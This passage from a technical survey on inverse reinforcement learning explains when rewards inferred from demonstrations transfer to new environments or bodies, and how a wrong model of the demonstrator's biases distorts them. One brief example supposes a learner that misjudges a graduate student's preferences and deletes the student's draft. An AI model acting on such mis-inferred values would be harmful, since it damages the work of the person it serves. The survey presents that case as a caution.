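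Two states are linked if the agent can reach either one in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. When each action has only one possible outcome, one demonstrator's behavior determines a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if all the states are linked.

A chessboard shows what can go wrong when states are not all linked. Suppose the demonstrator must move one square up, down, left or right at every step, so it alternates between white and black. With a discount factor of 0.9, a learner could add 9 to the reward of every white square and subtract 10 from every black one without changing the best policy, because each white bonus cancels the next black penalty, which is discounted to 9. But if a new environment allows standing still, a learner with this reward may stay on a white square to collect the bonus forever. If the demonstrator had also been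 able to stand still, all the squares would have been linked and the problem would not have arisen.

This requires that the true reward depend only on the state. A state-only reward can't represent a driver's dislike of sharp steering or the energy a robot's motor uses. Sometimes the error can be detected from the data, because no state-only reward fits the demonstrator's policy.

### A reward with its sign reversed

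Most of these theorems assume that the learner knows each policy exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour constructed a tiny example in which knowing the policies almost exactly isn't enough.

An agent has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions. The discount factor is 0.9 and the temperature is 1. The agent earns 1 for each step in state 1 and nothing in state 0. There are two demonstrators:

- The first lands in state 0 with probability 0.75, whatever it does.
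- The second lands in state 0 with probability 0.25, except that action 0 in state 0 raises this to 0.25 + β, where β is small.

Now suppose the learner infers the exact negative of the true reward, so that each step in state 1 gives a reward of −1. The first demonstrator's actions have no effect, so it chooses at random under either reward. With β = 0.01, the second demonstrator chooses action 1 in state 0 about 50.2% of the time under the true reward and would choose it about 49.8% of the time under the reversed one. It would take roughly 50,000 recorded choices in that state to tell these rates apart with reasonable confidence.

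The rank condition nevertheless holds for every β above zero. With unlimited data, the two demonstrators would determine the reward.

The error causes a large loss in a third environment, where the agent's actions affect the next state. In state 0, action 0 stays there and action 1 leads to state 1, which the agent can never leave. (The paper's formula for these dynamics seems to contain a misprint, since it gives a loss of about 1.1, while the version here reproduces the published figure.) At each step in state 0, an agent with the true reward leaves with a probability of about 79%, compared with 4% for an agent with the reversed reward.

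An agent that starts in state 0 scores 5.9 instead of 15.5, measured by the true reward plus the entropy bonus. There is no loss when starting in state 1, because both agents stay there, so the average loss over the two starting states is about 4.81.

Cao and colleagues had already warned that their equations could be close to unsolvable in practice, and Rolland and colleagues had given a safety margin for estimated transition probabilities. The example shows that an engineer could check the rank condition, fit both demonstrators almost perfectly, and still end up with a policy that avoids the goal.

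### Measuring how different two environments are

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use an angle rather than a yes-or-no condition. Each possible reward is a point in a space with one dimension for every state-action pair. The rewards that fit one demonstrator form a flat sheet through the true reward, and the dynamics determine its tilt. Two demonstrators give two sheets, and the true reward lies where they cross.

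With limited data, each sheet has some thickness. If the sheets cross at a steep angle, they overlap only near the true reward. If they are almost parallel, as in the two-state example, the overlap extends far from the true reward and can include a reward with the wrong sign.

Principal angles make this precise. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one sheet and a direction in the other. It is always zero, because every sheet contains the direction that adds a constant. The second is the smallest angle among the directions perpendicular to that one. The rank condition requires only that this second angle, ω, is above zero, while the new theorem uses its size. If each demonstrator is within ε of optimal under the inferred reward, the loss in any new environment is at most

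ε / (ησ sin²(ω/2)),

where η and σ are constants that depend on the problem. All else equal, an angle of 10° makes this bound about 66 times looser than a right angle does.

The angle can be a poor measure of how different two environments look. For example, if an agent lands in state 0 with probability 0.75 in one environment and 0.25 in the other, whatever action it takes, the two sheets are parallel and the second demonstrator adds no information.

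In simulations, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour placed one demonstrator in a grid with a north wind and the other in a grid with an east wind, and gave the learner between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations from each. Stronger winds widened the angle, and the inferred reward then transferred better, both to a grid with a south wind and to a windless grid in which the actions had swapped meanings.

The bound is too loose to certify a real system. With the usual entropy bonus, the constants include a factor of exp(2R/(λ(1 − γ))), where R is the largest possible reward. For R = 1, λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, that factor is about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large, but stress that they cover the worst case. In practice, the theorem is useful for comparing pairs of environments to see which should give the more reliable reward.

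A separate theorem covers a single demonstrator and a small change in the dynamics. The loss is at most 2/η times the larger of 2ε/σ and D² sin²(ω_max), where D is the greatest distance between any two candidate rewards and ω_max is the largest principal angle between the old and new dynamics. The second term remains even with perfect knowledge of the demonstrator's policy, which fits the earlier proof that exact transfer is impossible, but it shrinks as the environments become more alike. A reward inferred from taxi drivers in one city should therefore still work if a junction becomes slightly slower, but it may not if the junction is rebuilt.

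### Estimating the reward and the new policy together

Two papers from 2026 deal with limited data, the usual situation in practice. Hao and colleagues start from the standard two-step method, in which the learner first infers a reward from the source data, then treats it as correct when planning in the target environment. Any error from fitting the source data therefore carries over into the target's reward.

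Their alternative solves the equations for both environments at once. The source estimate can then adjust to its effect on the target, and the leftover fitting error cancels out to a first approximation. Errors from seeing too few transitions in either environment remain.

The method can't resolve the shaping ambiguity without an "anchor", an assumption about the reward of some reference action in each state. In a medical problem, the anchor might fix the reward for giving no treatment. With a false anchor, the method would select a reward that fits the source but may fail in the target. The main analysis also assumes that the demonstrator's policy is known and that the source data cover the situations the target policy will encounter. Halving the resulting bound on the loss takes about 16 times as much data from both environments.

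Hao and colleagues tested the method on a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with 128 patient states and 8 combinations of treatments. Patients responded differently in the target environment than in the source. The learner had 2,500 simulated patient histories from the source and 25,000 from the target. The results below are averages over 10 datasets, with 10 training runs on each.

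| Measure, at the lowest temperature tested | Two steps | Joint |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error in the value of each state | 83.38 | 6.74 |
| Squared error in the value of each action | 5.41 | 3.17 |
| Loss compared with the best policy | 0.171 | 0.168 |

The joint method predicts patient outcomes far more accurately than the simpler method, but its treatment decisions are only about 2% better. At the two higher temperatures, the loss fell by about 4% and 1%. A learner can badly misjudge a patient's outcome and still rank the treatments correctly. The simpler method did almost as well here for someone who only wants a good policy, but the joint method is more attractive if doctors also need the predictions.

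### Choosing where to collect demonstrations

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, return to Amin and Singh's question of which environments to use. They have in mind a laboratory that can easily change an object's weight or friction but needs a skilled operator for each demonstration.

Their learner chooses from a finite set of dynamics. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the demonstrator's temperature is known. The learner warms up by requesting demonstrations from each environment in turn. It then uses its current estimate to calculate how strongly the best policy in each environment depends on the weights that remain uncertain, and requests the next demonstration from the environment where that dependence is strongest.

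After the warm-up, the bound on the loss in the worst of the available environments falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on the number of independent weights to learn, not the number of available environments. Taking turns among the environments has a weaker guarantee. If only one environment in 100 is informative, 99 of every 100 demonstrations come from the uninformative ones. For environments outside the set, the bound has an extra term for any aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveal, and no amount of data removes it.

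Villin and colleagues ran one set of tests on randomly generated problems with 20 states, 5 actions and 10 training environments. They measured the learner's worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments after 100 demonstrations. They used two kinds of training set, one in which every pair of environments differed strongly and one in which some pairs were much more alike than others. The comparison included an earlier active method that seeks out environments where the current estimate is expected to perform worst.

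| Method | Loss × 100, evenly varied set | Loss × 100, unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|
| New method without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| New method with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier active method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

Choosing carefully helps most when the environments vary unevenly. When they are all about equally different, taking turns is nearly as good.

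The last two rows are relevant to the old claim that the reward is the most transferable description of a task. With demonstrations from only one environment, IRL did worse in new environments than copying the demonstrator. A reward with an unresolved shaping term can lead a planner to choose the wrong actions, while a cloned policy only repeats the behavior it learned. These environments were random, so the methods may rank differently on real road networks, where a change usually leaves most of the network intact.

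The largest saving came in a set of 100 mazes with 49 squares each, where the learner did as well with 20 demonstrations as one that took turns did with 100. The paper's headline figure of up to five times fewer demonstrations comes from this result, but the learner used the version without a warm-up, which the theorem doesn't cover. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations. Villin and colleagues can't compute how long the warm-up needs to be, so they set it to a third of the budget, which appears to be too cautious.

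The learner often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. A demonstrator in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that the ordinary squares are all equally rewarding. A demonstration that fails at the task may therefore be the most useful one for inferring a reward.

### What the guarantees assume

All of these theorems assume that the demonstrators share one reward. If they don't, data from an extra environment can mislead the learner. Suppose the first city's commuters care only about tolls and the second city's only about time. In the first city, the slow route has a toll, and 80% take the fast, free route. In the second, 80% take the fast route despite its toll. Weights of −0.139 per minute and zero per toll fit both cities perfectly, so the learner infers that nobody minds tolls. If the first city then moves its toll to the fast route, the learner predicts that 80% will still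 take it, but only 20% do.

The theorems also measure success by the demonstrator's reward, so they don't address a reward mismatch. They require the source and target to have the same states and actions, so they cover a new road layout or a heavier object, but not a camera in a different place or a robot hand with fewer fingers. The largest problem in these papers has only 400 states, and the demonstrators in the tests are programs that follow the assumed model exactly. Villin and colleagues suggest extending their method to neural networks by treating the last layer as the weighted sum, but they haven't tested this.

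All of these theorems except Amin and Singh's also assume a particular kind of noise in the demonstrator's choices, because the frequency of each mistake reveals how much reward it loses. A demonstrator who always takes the best action reveals less about the reward, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour find that their bounds get worse as the noise decreases.

Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that people don't follow this idealised model, though their results also hold for some other forms of noise. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, like Villin and colleagues, allow for an imperfect demonstrator by adding an error term that grows with the demonstrator's distance from optimal behaviour. But measuring that distance requires the true reward, which the learner is trying to find.

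## What follows when the model of the demonstrator is wrong

Every IRL method needs a behavioural model, and most use one of three. In the formulas below, Q*(s, a) is again the return from taking action a in state s and then behaving optimally.

- **Optimal:** π(a | s) > 0 only if no other action in s has a higher Q*(s, a).
- **Boltzmann-rational:** π(a | s) is proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)), where a higher β means fewer mistakes.
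- **Maximum causal entropy:** π maximises the expected sum of γᵗ(r(sₜ, aₜ) + λH(π(· | sₜ))), where H is entropy and λ is the temperature.

The last two models can disagree about which action is most likely. Suppose one road leads to a single route with a return of 2, and another leads to ten routes with a return of 1 each. With β = λ = 1, the Boltzmann-rational driver takes the worse road 27% of the time. The maximum causal entropy driver takes it 79% of the time, because each of the ten routes adds to the road's probability.

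Real people fit none of these models exactly, and a learner tends to attribute whatever its model can't explain to the reward. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. A learner that attributes this to a preference for short-term rewards might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and might then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

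### The same behaviour under opposite goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a learner can infer if it assumes nothing about how people pursue their goals. They model a person as a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. The learner is given the exact policy, π = p(R), in every state, but not p or R.

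Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward R, there is a planner p for which p(R) = π. The proof uses the planner that ignores the reward and always returns π. Any reward can therefore explain any behaviour. Here are five explanations for why the taxi driver always takes the ring road.

| Inferred reward | Inferred planner | What a cab that optimises this reward does |
|---|---|---|
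| A minute costs 50 cents, and tolls cost their price | Picks the best route | Takes the ring road |
| Zero for everything | Follows a fixed habit, whatever the reward | Has no reason to prefer any route |
| 1 for each action the driver would take, 0 for others | Picks the highest immediate reward | Copies the driver |
| −1 for each action the driver would take, 0 for others | Picks the lowest immediate reward | Avoids whatever the driver would do |
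| A minute earns 50 cents, and tolls are welcome | Picks the worst route | Takes the tunnel |

Demonstrations from a second environment could resolve the ambiguity left by potential shaping, but they don't help here because each of these explanations can reproduce the driver's choices on every map. The learner also can't choose a policy that keeps its loss small under every reward. For any policy, there is some reward under which the loss is at least half the largest possible for any policy and any reward.

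The usual way out of such results is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. They argue as follows:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward that explain the driver can combine them to compute the driver's policy. The pair therefore can't be much simpler than the policy itself.
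2. The second, third and fourth rows of the table need only the driver's policy and a line or two of extra code, so they are close to the simplest explanations possible.
3. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward takes very little code, so the true explanation and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

This holds in any programming language that can express such operations briefly. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't change the result. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would rule out the three simple rows, but a mixture could still meet this requirement by using the habit in half of the states and the made-up reward in the other half.

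Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true explanation is much more complex than the simplest ones. It would have to specify the strength of every bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational. This argument about complexity is a conjecture, but the main conclusion doesn't depend on it. Step 3 already means that a learner can't use simplicity to determine whether the driver is trying to save money or waste it.

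People nevertheless judge each other's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from observation, and call these normative assumptions. A learner needs some too. It could assume that people are usually fairly good at getting what they want, which rules out the last row of the table. Or it could start with trips on which it already knows the driver's goal. If the driver is trying to save money on those trips and takes the cheapest route, the learner can rule out the planner "picks the worst route", both for those trips and for any others that the driver plans in the same way.

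Evidence other than behaviour might also help, since opposite goals can produce the same action. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet with a hand that only four tens can beat. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the tens.

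Inspecting Alice's reasoning would show whether she was thinking about the cards or about Bob's manner, but it would require knowing which brain activity represents the cards. Asking her is easier, but people's reports of their own values can change with something as minor as the order of the questions.

### Errors that leave the reward usable

Practical IRL methods assume a behavioural model, and Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors each of the three standard models can tolerate. In their analysis, the learner assumes that a model f maps rewards to policies, but the actual mapping is g. Given unlimited data, the learner infers a reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R), where R is the true reward.

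They judge R′ by two standards. The lenient one requires R′ and R to have the same optimal policies, and the strict one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

For the lenient standard, let F be the set of models that, for every reward, give every action a positive probability in every state and give the highest probability to exactly the optimal actions. The theorem reads:

*Let f be a model in F that can produce every policy in which all actions have positive probability. Then f is robust to demonstrators who follow g if and only if g is in F and g ≠ f.*

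Here "robust" means that R′ always meets the lenient standard and that g never produces a policy that f rules out. The definition also requires g ≠ f, because otherwise the model would contain no error.

For the proof, suppose g is in F, and let π = f(R′) = g(R) be the observed policy. The most probable actions in π are the optimal actions for R′ because f is in F, and the optimal actions for R because g is in F, so both rewards have the same optimal actions. Conversely, suppose g sometimes makes a non-optimal action the most probable one. The learner can still find a reward that fits, because f can produce every policy of this kind, but that reward makes the wrong action optimal.

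The Boltzmann-rational model meets the conditions on f, so a learner that uses it can find the best policy even if it misjudges how often people make mistakes and which mistakes they make. Suppose a commuter takes the best of three routes 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, though one adds five minutes and the other adds an hour. The learner identifies the best route but concludes that the other two are equally good. If the best route isn't available to the learner, it may well choose the route that adds an hour.

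This commuter fails the strict standard. Under that standard, the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates only a wrong value of β, which just rescales the reward, and the maximum-causal-entropy model tolerates only a wrong λ. The optimal model tolerates no error under either standard, because it assumes the demonstrated actions are exactly the optimal ones, so any change in those actions changes the inferred reward.

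It therefore matters most whether a demonstrator's mistakes are random or systematic. A commuter who is occasionally careless still takes the best route most often. But a short-sighted commuter who always joins the fastest-moving road at the first junction may usually take a worse route, and the theorem then gives no guarantee.

### Wrong discount factors and wrong dynamics

The learner must also know the demonstrator's discount factor. Suppose someone takes a prize worth 10 today over one worth 12 tomorrow because their daily discount factor is 0.8, which reduces the later prize to 9.6. A learner that assumes a factor of 0.95 concludes that the later prize is worth less than about 10.5 to them, when they are only impatient. An assistant that is willing to wait would then still collect the smaller prize for them.

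Skalse and Abate proved that none of the standard models tolerates any error in the discount factor, as long as actions affect what happens next. Their proof uses potential shaping. They add γ₁X to the reward for entering a state that the agent can choose whether to visit, and subtract X from the reward for leaving it one step later. These changes cancel for an agent with discount factor γ₁, but give an agent with discount factor γ₂ a net bonus of (γ₁ − γ₂)X per visit. If γ₁ is 0.99, γ₂ is 0.95 and X is 1,000, the bonus is 40, which could outweigh everything else in the reward.

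*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that even a very small error in the discount factor can leave the inferred reward far from the true one. The paper measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank policies identically, to 1, the distance between opposite rewards. However small the error, the distance can be about 0.5 or more, because X can be as large as we like. If γ₂ is 0.989, an X of 40,000 produces the same bonus of 40.

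Wrong dynamics cause the same problem. Behaviour depends on the average reward over an action's possible outcomes, so a learner can't tell how the reward is divided among them. Consider two versions of a bet on a coin:

| Reward for heads | Reward for tails | Average if heads has a 50% chance | Average if heads has a 51% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,005 | −995 | 5 | 25 |
| −995 | 1,005 | 5 | −15 |

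Both versions lead to the same behaviour when the coin is fair, but when it is slightly biased, the bet is attractive under one version and a mistake under the other.

The same calculation shows that transfer to new dynamics is limited even when the behavioural model is correct. Skalse and Abate proved that if any transition probability or the discount factor changes, the rewards that fit the demonstrations include some that are as far apart as possible in the target environment. Changing only where trips start does not cause this problem.

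These results are compatible with Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's theorem that a small change in the dynamics causes only a small loss, because their bound depends on how far apart the candidate rewards can be, whereas Skalse and Abate allow rewards of any size. A learner that penalises large rewards is unlikely to choose 1,005 and −995 when 5 and 5 fit equally well. The negative results therefore describe what the data can't rule out, rather than what a learner will usually infer. Restricting the possible rewards can even remove the problem. For example, if only one transition carries a reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best.

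Their theorem on small errors in the observed policy calls for similar caution. Under any model in which behaviour varies smoothly with the reward, such errors can reverse the inferred reward. But the proof relies on rewards so close to zero that the demonstrator acts almost at random, and a learner could exclude these by setting a minimum reward size.

Demonstrators can be wrong about the dynamics too. Suppose the taxi driver values a minute at $2 but wrongly believes that the tunnel takes 30 minutes instead of 20. The ring road costs the driver $52 and the tunnel seems to cost $66, so the driver takes the ring road, even though the tunnel actually costs $46. A learner that assumes the driver knows the true times infers that a minute is worth less than a dollar, and it sends the driverless cab round the ring road as well.

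Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) addressed this problem in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* by inferring people's beliefs about the dynamics from their behaviour. But a well-informed driver who values a minute at 50 cents and a misinformed one who values it at $2 fit the log of airport runs equally well. To tell them apart, the learner needs other information, such as trips with a known goal or the driver's estimate of how long the tunnel takes.

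### Biased demonstrators in simulation

These theorems cover the worst case. To see how much a wrong model matters in more ordinary cases, researchers need demonstrators whose true rewards they know, which rules out real people. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, therefore simulated biased demonstrators by altering parts of the calculation that value iteration repeats:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ T(s′ | s, a) [r + γV(s′)], summing over s′.

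Softening the maximum makes the planner make random mistakes, shifting the probabilities towards good outcomes makes it optimistic, and stopping after a few repetitions makes it short-sighted. Other changes produce loss aversion or an illusion of control.

Chan and colleagues first tested these demonstrators on 20 random decision problems, each with 10 states, 2 actions and 64 possible rewards. The learner knew the demonstrator's bias and updated its beliefs exactly. With 30 recorded steps, every bias except loss aversion had some strength at which the learner inferred the reward better than from a rational demonstrator. They chose the best strength for each bias, and many settings made inference worse, so this doesn't mean that biases usually help.

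A driving simulation shows why a bias can help. A driver has to merge and has one of four possible rewards, which differ in how much speed counts. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two other cars under all four rewards. A driver who plans three or five steps ahead does the same unless speed counts a lot, in which case the driver leaves the road to overtake the car in front.

| Steps planned ahead | Information gained about the reward (maximum 1.386) | Similarity of inferred and true reward (maximum 1) | Normalised return from using the inferred reward |
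|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The most far-sighted driver reveals almost nothing. The three-step driver reveals about as much as the answer to one yes-or-no question, because there are two distinct behaviours to observe. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when giving demonstrations. The last two columns come from a second inference method.

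This requires the learner to know the demonstrator's bias. When Chan and colleagues gave the learner a Boltzmann-rational model instead, inference became so poor that the learner could do better by ignoring the demonstrations and keeping its initial beliefs. In one grid, a short-sighted demonstrator walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is too far away for it to consider. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the distant reward can't be much larger.

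However, even an imperfect model of the demonstrator could help. In many cases, a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. The same was true of a learner that represented short-sightedness as a low discount factor when the demonstrator was planning only a few steps ahead. But each simulated demonstrator had a single bias from a known list, whereas a real person has a mixture of biases, including some that psychologists may not have discovered.

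### Learning the bias from data

If nobody knows the bias, a learner could try to infer it along with the reward. Shah and colleagues tested this on random grids of 14 × 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty. They simulated six demonstrators:

- one that planned optimally
- two that overvalued immediate rewards, one of which foresaw its own temptation and took a detour to avoid it
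- one that planned only a few steps ahead
- one that was overconfident about where its moves would lead, and one that was underconfident

They also made a noisy version of each. The learner represented the planner as a neural network that takes a map and a reward and outputs a policy. The learner could adjust the network to fit the demonstrator's behaviour, or hold the network fixed and adjust the reward.

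They tried both normative assumptions described above. In one version, the learner was given the rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 demonstrations, learned the planner from those and then inferred the other 1,000 rewards. In the other, it was given no rewards but started with a network trained to imitate an optimal planner. The scores below are the share of the maximum reward that an optimal planner earned when it used the inferred reward, averaged over the six demonstrators of each kind.

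| Method | Demonstrators without noise | Demonstrators with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Assume an optimal demonstrator | 87% | 47% |
| Assume a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | 75% | 85% |
| Learn the planner, with some rewards known | 87% | 92% |
| Learn the planner, starting from an optimal one | 87% | 86% |
| Learn the planner with neither assumption | 3% | 3% |
| Exact near-optimal planner in place of the network | 96% | 48% |

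Learning the planner was the safer choice when the type of demonstrator was unknown. But the network only approximates planning, and when the demonstrators had no noise, an exact planner that ignored their biases beat every method that used the network. Shah and colleagues conclude that the approximation hurts performance more than learning the biases helps. Their results support this only for demonstrators without noise, since the exact planner did far worse than the learned ones on the noisy half.

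The 3% score is an example of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem in practice. Without either assumption, the learner found a planner and a reward that together fitted the behaviour, but the reward was almost useless by itself. Shah and colleagues also moved the walls of the grids, left the rewards in place, and measured how well each method predicted the demonstrator's actions. These are the results for the optimal demonstrator.

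| Method | Actions predicted correctly | Share of the maximum reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the planner with neither assumption | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Learn the planner, starting from an optimal one | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Exact near-optimal planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |

Several actions are often equally good, which makes it hard to predict behaviour with high accuracy. Even so, ranking the methods by how well they predicted behaviour gives the exact reverse of ranking them by how good their inferred rewards were.

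Whether this matters depends on what the reward is for. The first method is the best choice for someone who only wants to imitate the demonstrator, because the errors in its planner and its reward cancel out, even after the walls move. They stop cancelling when an engineer replaces the learned planner with a better one, which produces the score of 2.6%. A false reward is therefore good enough for copying people, mistakes included, but not for a machine that should help them get what they want or outperform them at their own task. With real people there is no true reward to check against, so an engineer who judges methods by how well they predict behaviour could choose the worst one for helping or outperforming people.

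## Simulated experiments in which the demonstrator's environment or body differs

In a simulator, a programmer writes the reward, so researchers can hide it from the learner during training and use it afterwards to score the learner's behaviour. They can also train a separate program directly on the true reward in the target environment, which shows roughly how high a score is possible there. They can double the friction in a robot's joints and change nothing else, so they know the cause if the learner fails.

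The simulated worlds are simple. Most of the robots are arms with two or three segments that move in a plane, four-legged "ants", or half-cheetahs, which are two-legged runners that move only in a vertical plane. Almost all the demonstrators are programs that researchers trained on the true reward. They are more consistent than people and don't have human biases.

### Dynamics, body and viewpoint

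The experiments include all three kinds of environment mismatch.

- **Dynamics:** The states and actions are the same, but the actions have different effects. Raychaudhuri, Paul and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-domain Imitation from Observations*, doubled the friction in the demonstrator's arm.
- **Body:** The states and actions themselves differ. The standard ant has eight motors and the half-cheetah has six, so a list of motor commands for one is meaningless for the other.
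- **Viewpoint:** The body and its motion are the same, but the recording shows them from another angle. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning*, used one view in which a joint at position (1, 1) appears at (1, 0.7) and another in which it appears at (−1, −1).

The distinction between a change in dynamics and a change in body is not always clear. If an engineer disables a simulated ant's leg, the ant can still send commands to that leg, so formally only the dynamics have changed, but an observer would say the ant has a different body.

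An inferred reward is a function of the demonstrator's states. A learner with the same states can train on that reward directly, but a learner with a different body or viewpoint first needs a mapping between its own states and the demonstrator's.

### Training again on an inferred reward

In Ho and Ermon's adversarial imitation, a fully trained classifier outputs ½ everywhere and is useless as a reward. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by building the learner's own action probabilities into the classifier:

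D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / (exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a | s)).

The classifier's output, D, is the estimated probability that a step came from the demonstrator. Training still ends with D = ½, but this now requires exp f = π, so f retains the information that D has lost.

On its own, that information doesn't transfer well. At a junction where the demonstrator turns left 80% of the time, f ends up at ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22 for left and ln 0.2 ≈ −1.61 for right. A planner that maximises f turns left, and it would still turn left after the city had rebuilt the junction. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

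f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function h absorbs potential shaping, which leaves g as a reward that depends only on the state. The whole method, called adversarial IRL, works as follows:

1. The learner acts in the source environment with its current policy.
2. The classifier trains to distinguish the learner's steps from the demonstrator's, which adjusts g and h.
3. Reinforcement learning improves the policy, using log D − log(1 − D) as the reward. This equals f − log π.
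4. After many rounds of steps 1 to 3, the engineer keeps g, discards h and trains a new policy on g in the target environment.

Fu and colleagues first tested the method on random problems with 16 states, only one of which had a reward. The method recovered the true reward, and a policy trained on it was still optimal after they replaced the dynamics. When they let g depend on the action as well as the state, the policy did only slightly better than chance after the same change.

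Another experiment used a maze in which the way round a wall was on the left in the source environment and on the right in the target. The learner reached the goal consistently only with the state-only reward. With the other methods, it kept taking the old path, which was now blocked.

In the hardest test, the ant's two front legs were disabled and shrunk. The healthy ant runs sideways, but a disabled ant trained on the inferred reward turned to face forward and crawled on its hind legs, a gait that appeared in no demonstration. It scored 130, compared with 316 for one trained on the true reward and −59 for a policy that copied the healthy ant. The inferred reward therefore captured what the ant should do, but training on it achieved less than half the score of training on the true reward.

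A state-only reward can also make the learner perform worse when the environment and body stay the same. On the half-cheetah in its original environment, a learner scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 with an unrestricted one, compared with the demonstrator's 1,811. An engineer therefore has to decide before training whether to prepare for a change.

*Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a similar method whose reward also depends on the action, and presents this reward as transferable. But Fu and colleagues proved that if the true reward depends only on the state, a reward that depends on the action can't give the right policy under all dynamics.

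### Learning one reward from several bodies

Gui and Doshi (2025) are sceptical of these transfer results in *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*. They argue that adversarial IRL and two later methods lack theoretical guarantees, and that the rewards these methods learn are too closely tied to the demonstrator's paths to train a new policy from scratch. The first criticism is too strong, since adversarial IRL is supported by a theorem, although Cao and colleagues had to correct its conditions. The second is hard to reconcile with the experiment in which the ant learned to crawl.

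But their own measurements show that a reward inferred from a single source can be fragile. They inferred one reward from each of three half-cheetahs and used each reward to train all three.

| Source of the reward | Score with rear leg disabled | Score with front leg disabled | Score when healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear leg disabled | 4,867 | 533 | 3,159 |
| Front leg disabled | 832 | 5,319 | 3,352 |
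| Healthy | 2,684 | 3,018 | 6,212 |
| Demonstrator's own score | 5,052 | 5,499 | 6,420 |

Each reward worked well on the body it came from and badly on the others. These methods reward the learner for being in states that the demonstrator often visits, and a runner with a disabled rear leg spends its time in different postures from one with a disabled front leg. Demonstrations from only one body don't show which features of those states are due to the goal and which are due to the body.

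Gui and Doshi therefore infer one reward from at least two sources:

1. A shared encoder compresses each state into a short list of numbers, 10 for the half-cheetah and 16 for the ant. Each source has its own decoder, which learns to reconstruct the full state from this list.
2. A second network, the critic, measures how far the learner's compressed states are from the demonstrators'.
3. A small reward network, whose only input is the compressed state, learns from the critic which states are typical of the demonstrators.
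4. In the target environment, reinforcement learning trains a new policy using the same encoder and reward.

The compressed state is meant to keep what the sources have in common. When Gui and Doshi changed the numbers in an ant's state one at a time, the compressed state was most sensitive to the torso's forward speed, which matters regardless of which legs work.

A healthy half-cheetah trained with the reward inferred from 50 demonstrations by each of the two injured half-cheetahs scored 5,835, or 91% of the demonstrator's score. The best of three other methods reached 70%. On ants with new combinations of disabled legs, the method reached 87% and 88%, while the best alternative reached 77% and 73%.

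These scores depend heavily on the method's settings. The critic has a penalty that keeps its output smooth. Reducing the penalty's weight to a tenth lowered the healthy half-cheetah's score from 5,835 to 3,228, even though the scores on both sources rose. Another weight controls how simple the encoder is, and either halving it or multiplying it by 2.5 lowered the score to about 4,500, level with the best rival. The rivals all ran with their default settings. Without the target's true reward, an engineer couldn't tell which setting was best, and choosing by the source scores would have led to a bad one.

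Gui and Doshi also tried changing the task. A simulated robot arm learned from two feeding tasks, one with a patient who sat still and one with a patient whose tremor moved the target. It then had to scratch an itch. The arm scored −3.8, compared with −1.2 for a demonstrator trained on the task and −10.1 for the best competing method. But Gui and Doshi gave all the methods an extra reward for reaching the itch. That reward specified the new goal, so the inferred reward contributed only what the tasks share, such as moving a tool precisely to a chosen spot.

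### When the demonstrator's environment is out of reach

Both of these methods let the learner practise in the source environment while it infers the reward. This is easy in simulation but impossible for someone who has only an old log of another company's lorries. The simplest alternative is to infer the reward as if the demonstrations came from the learner's own environment. In *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) worked out how much this can reduce the learner's performance.

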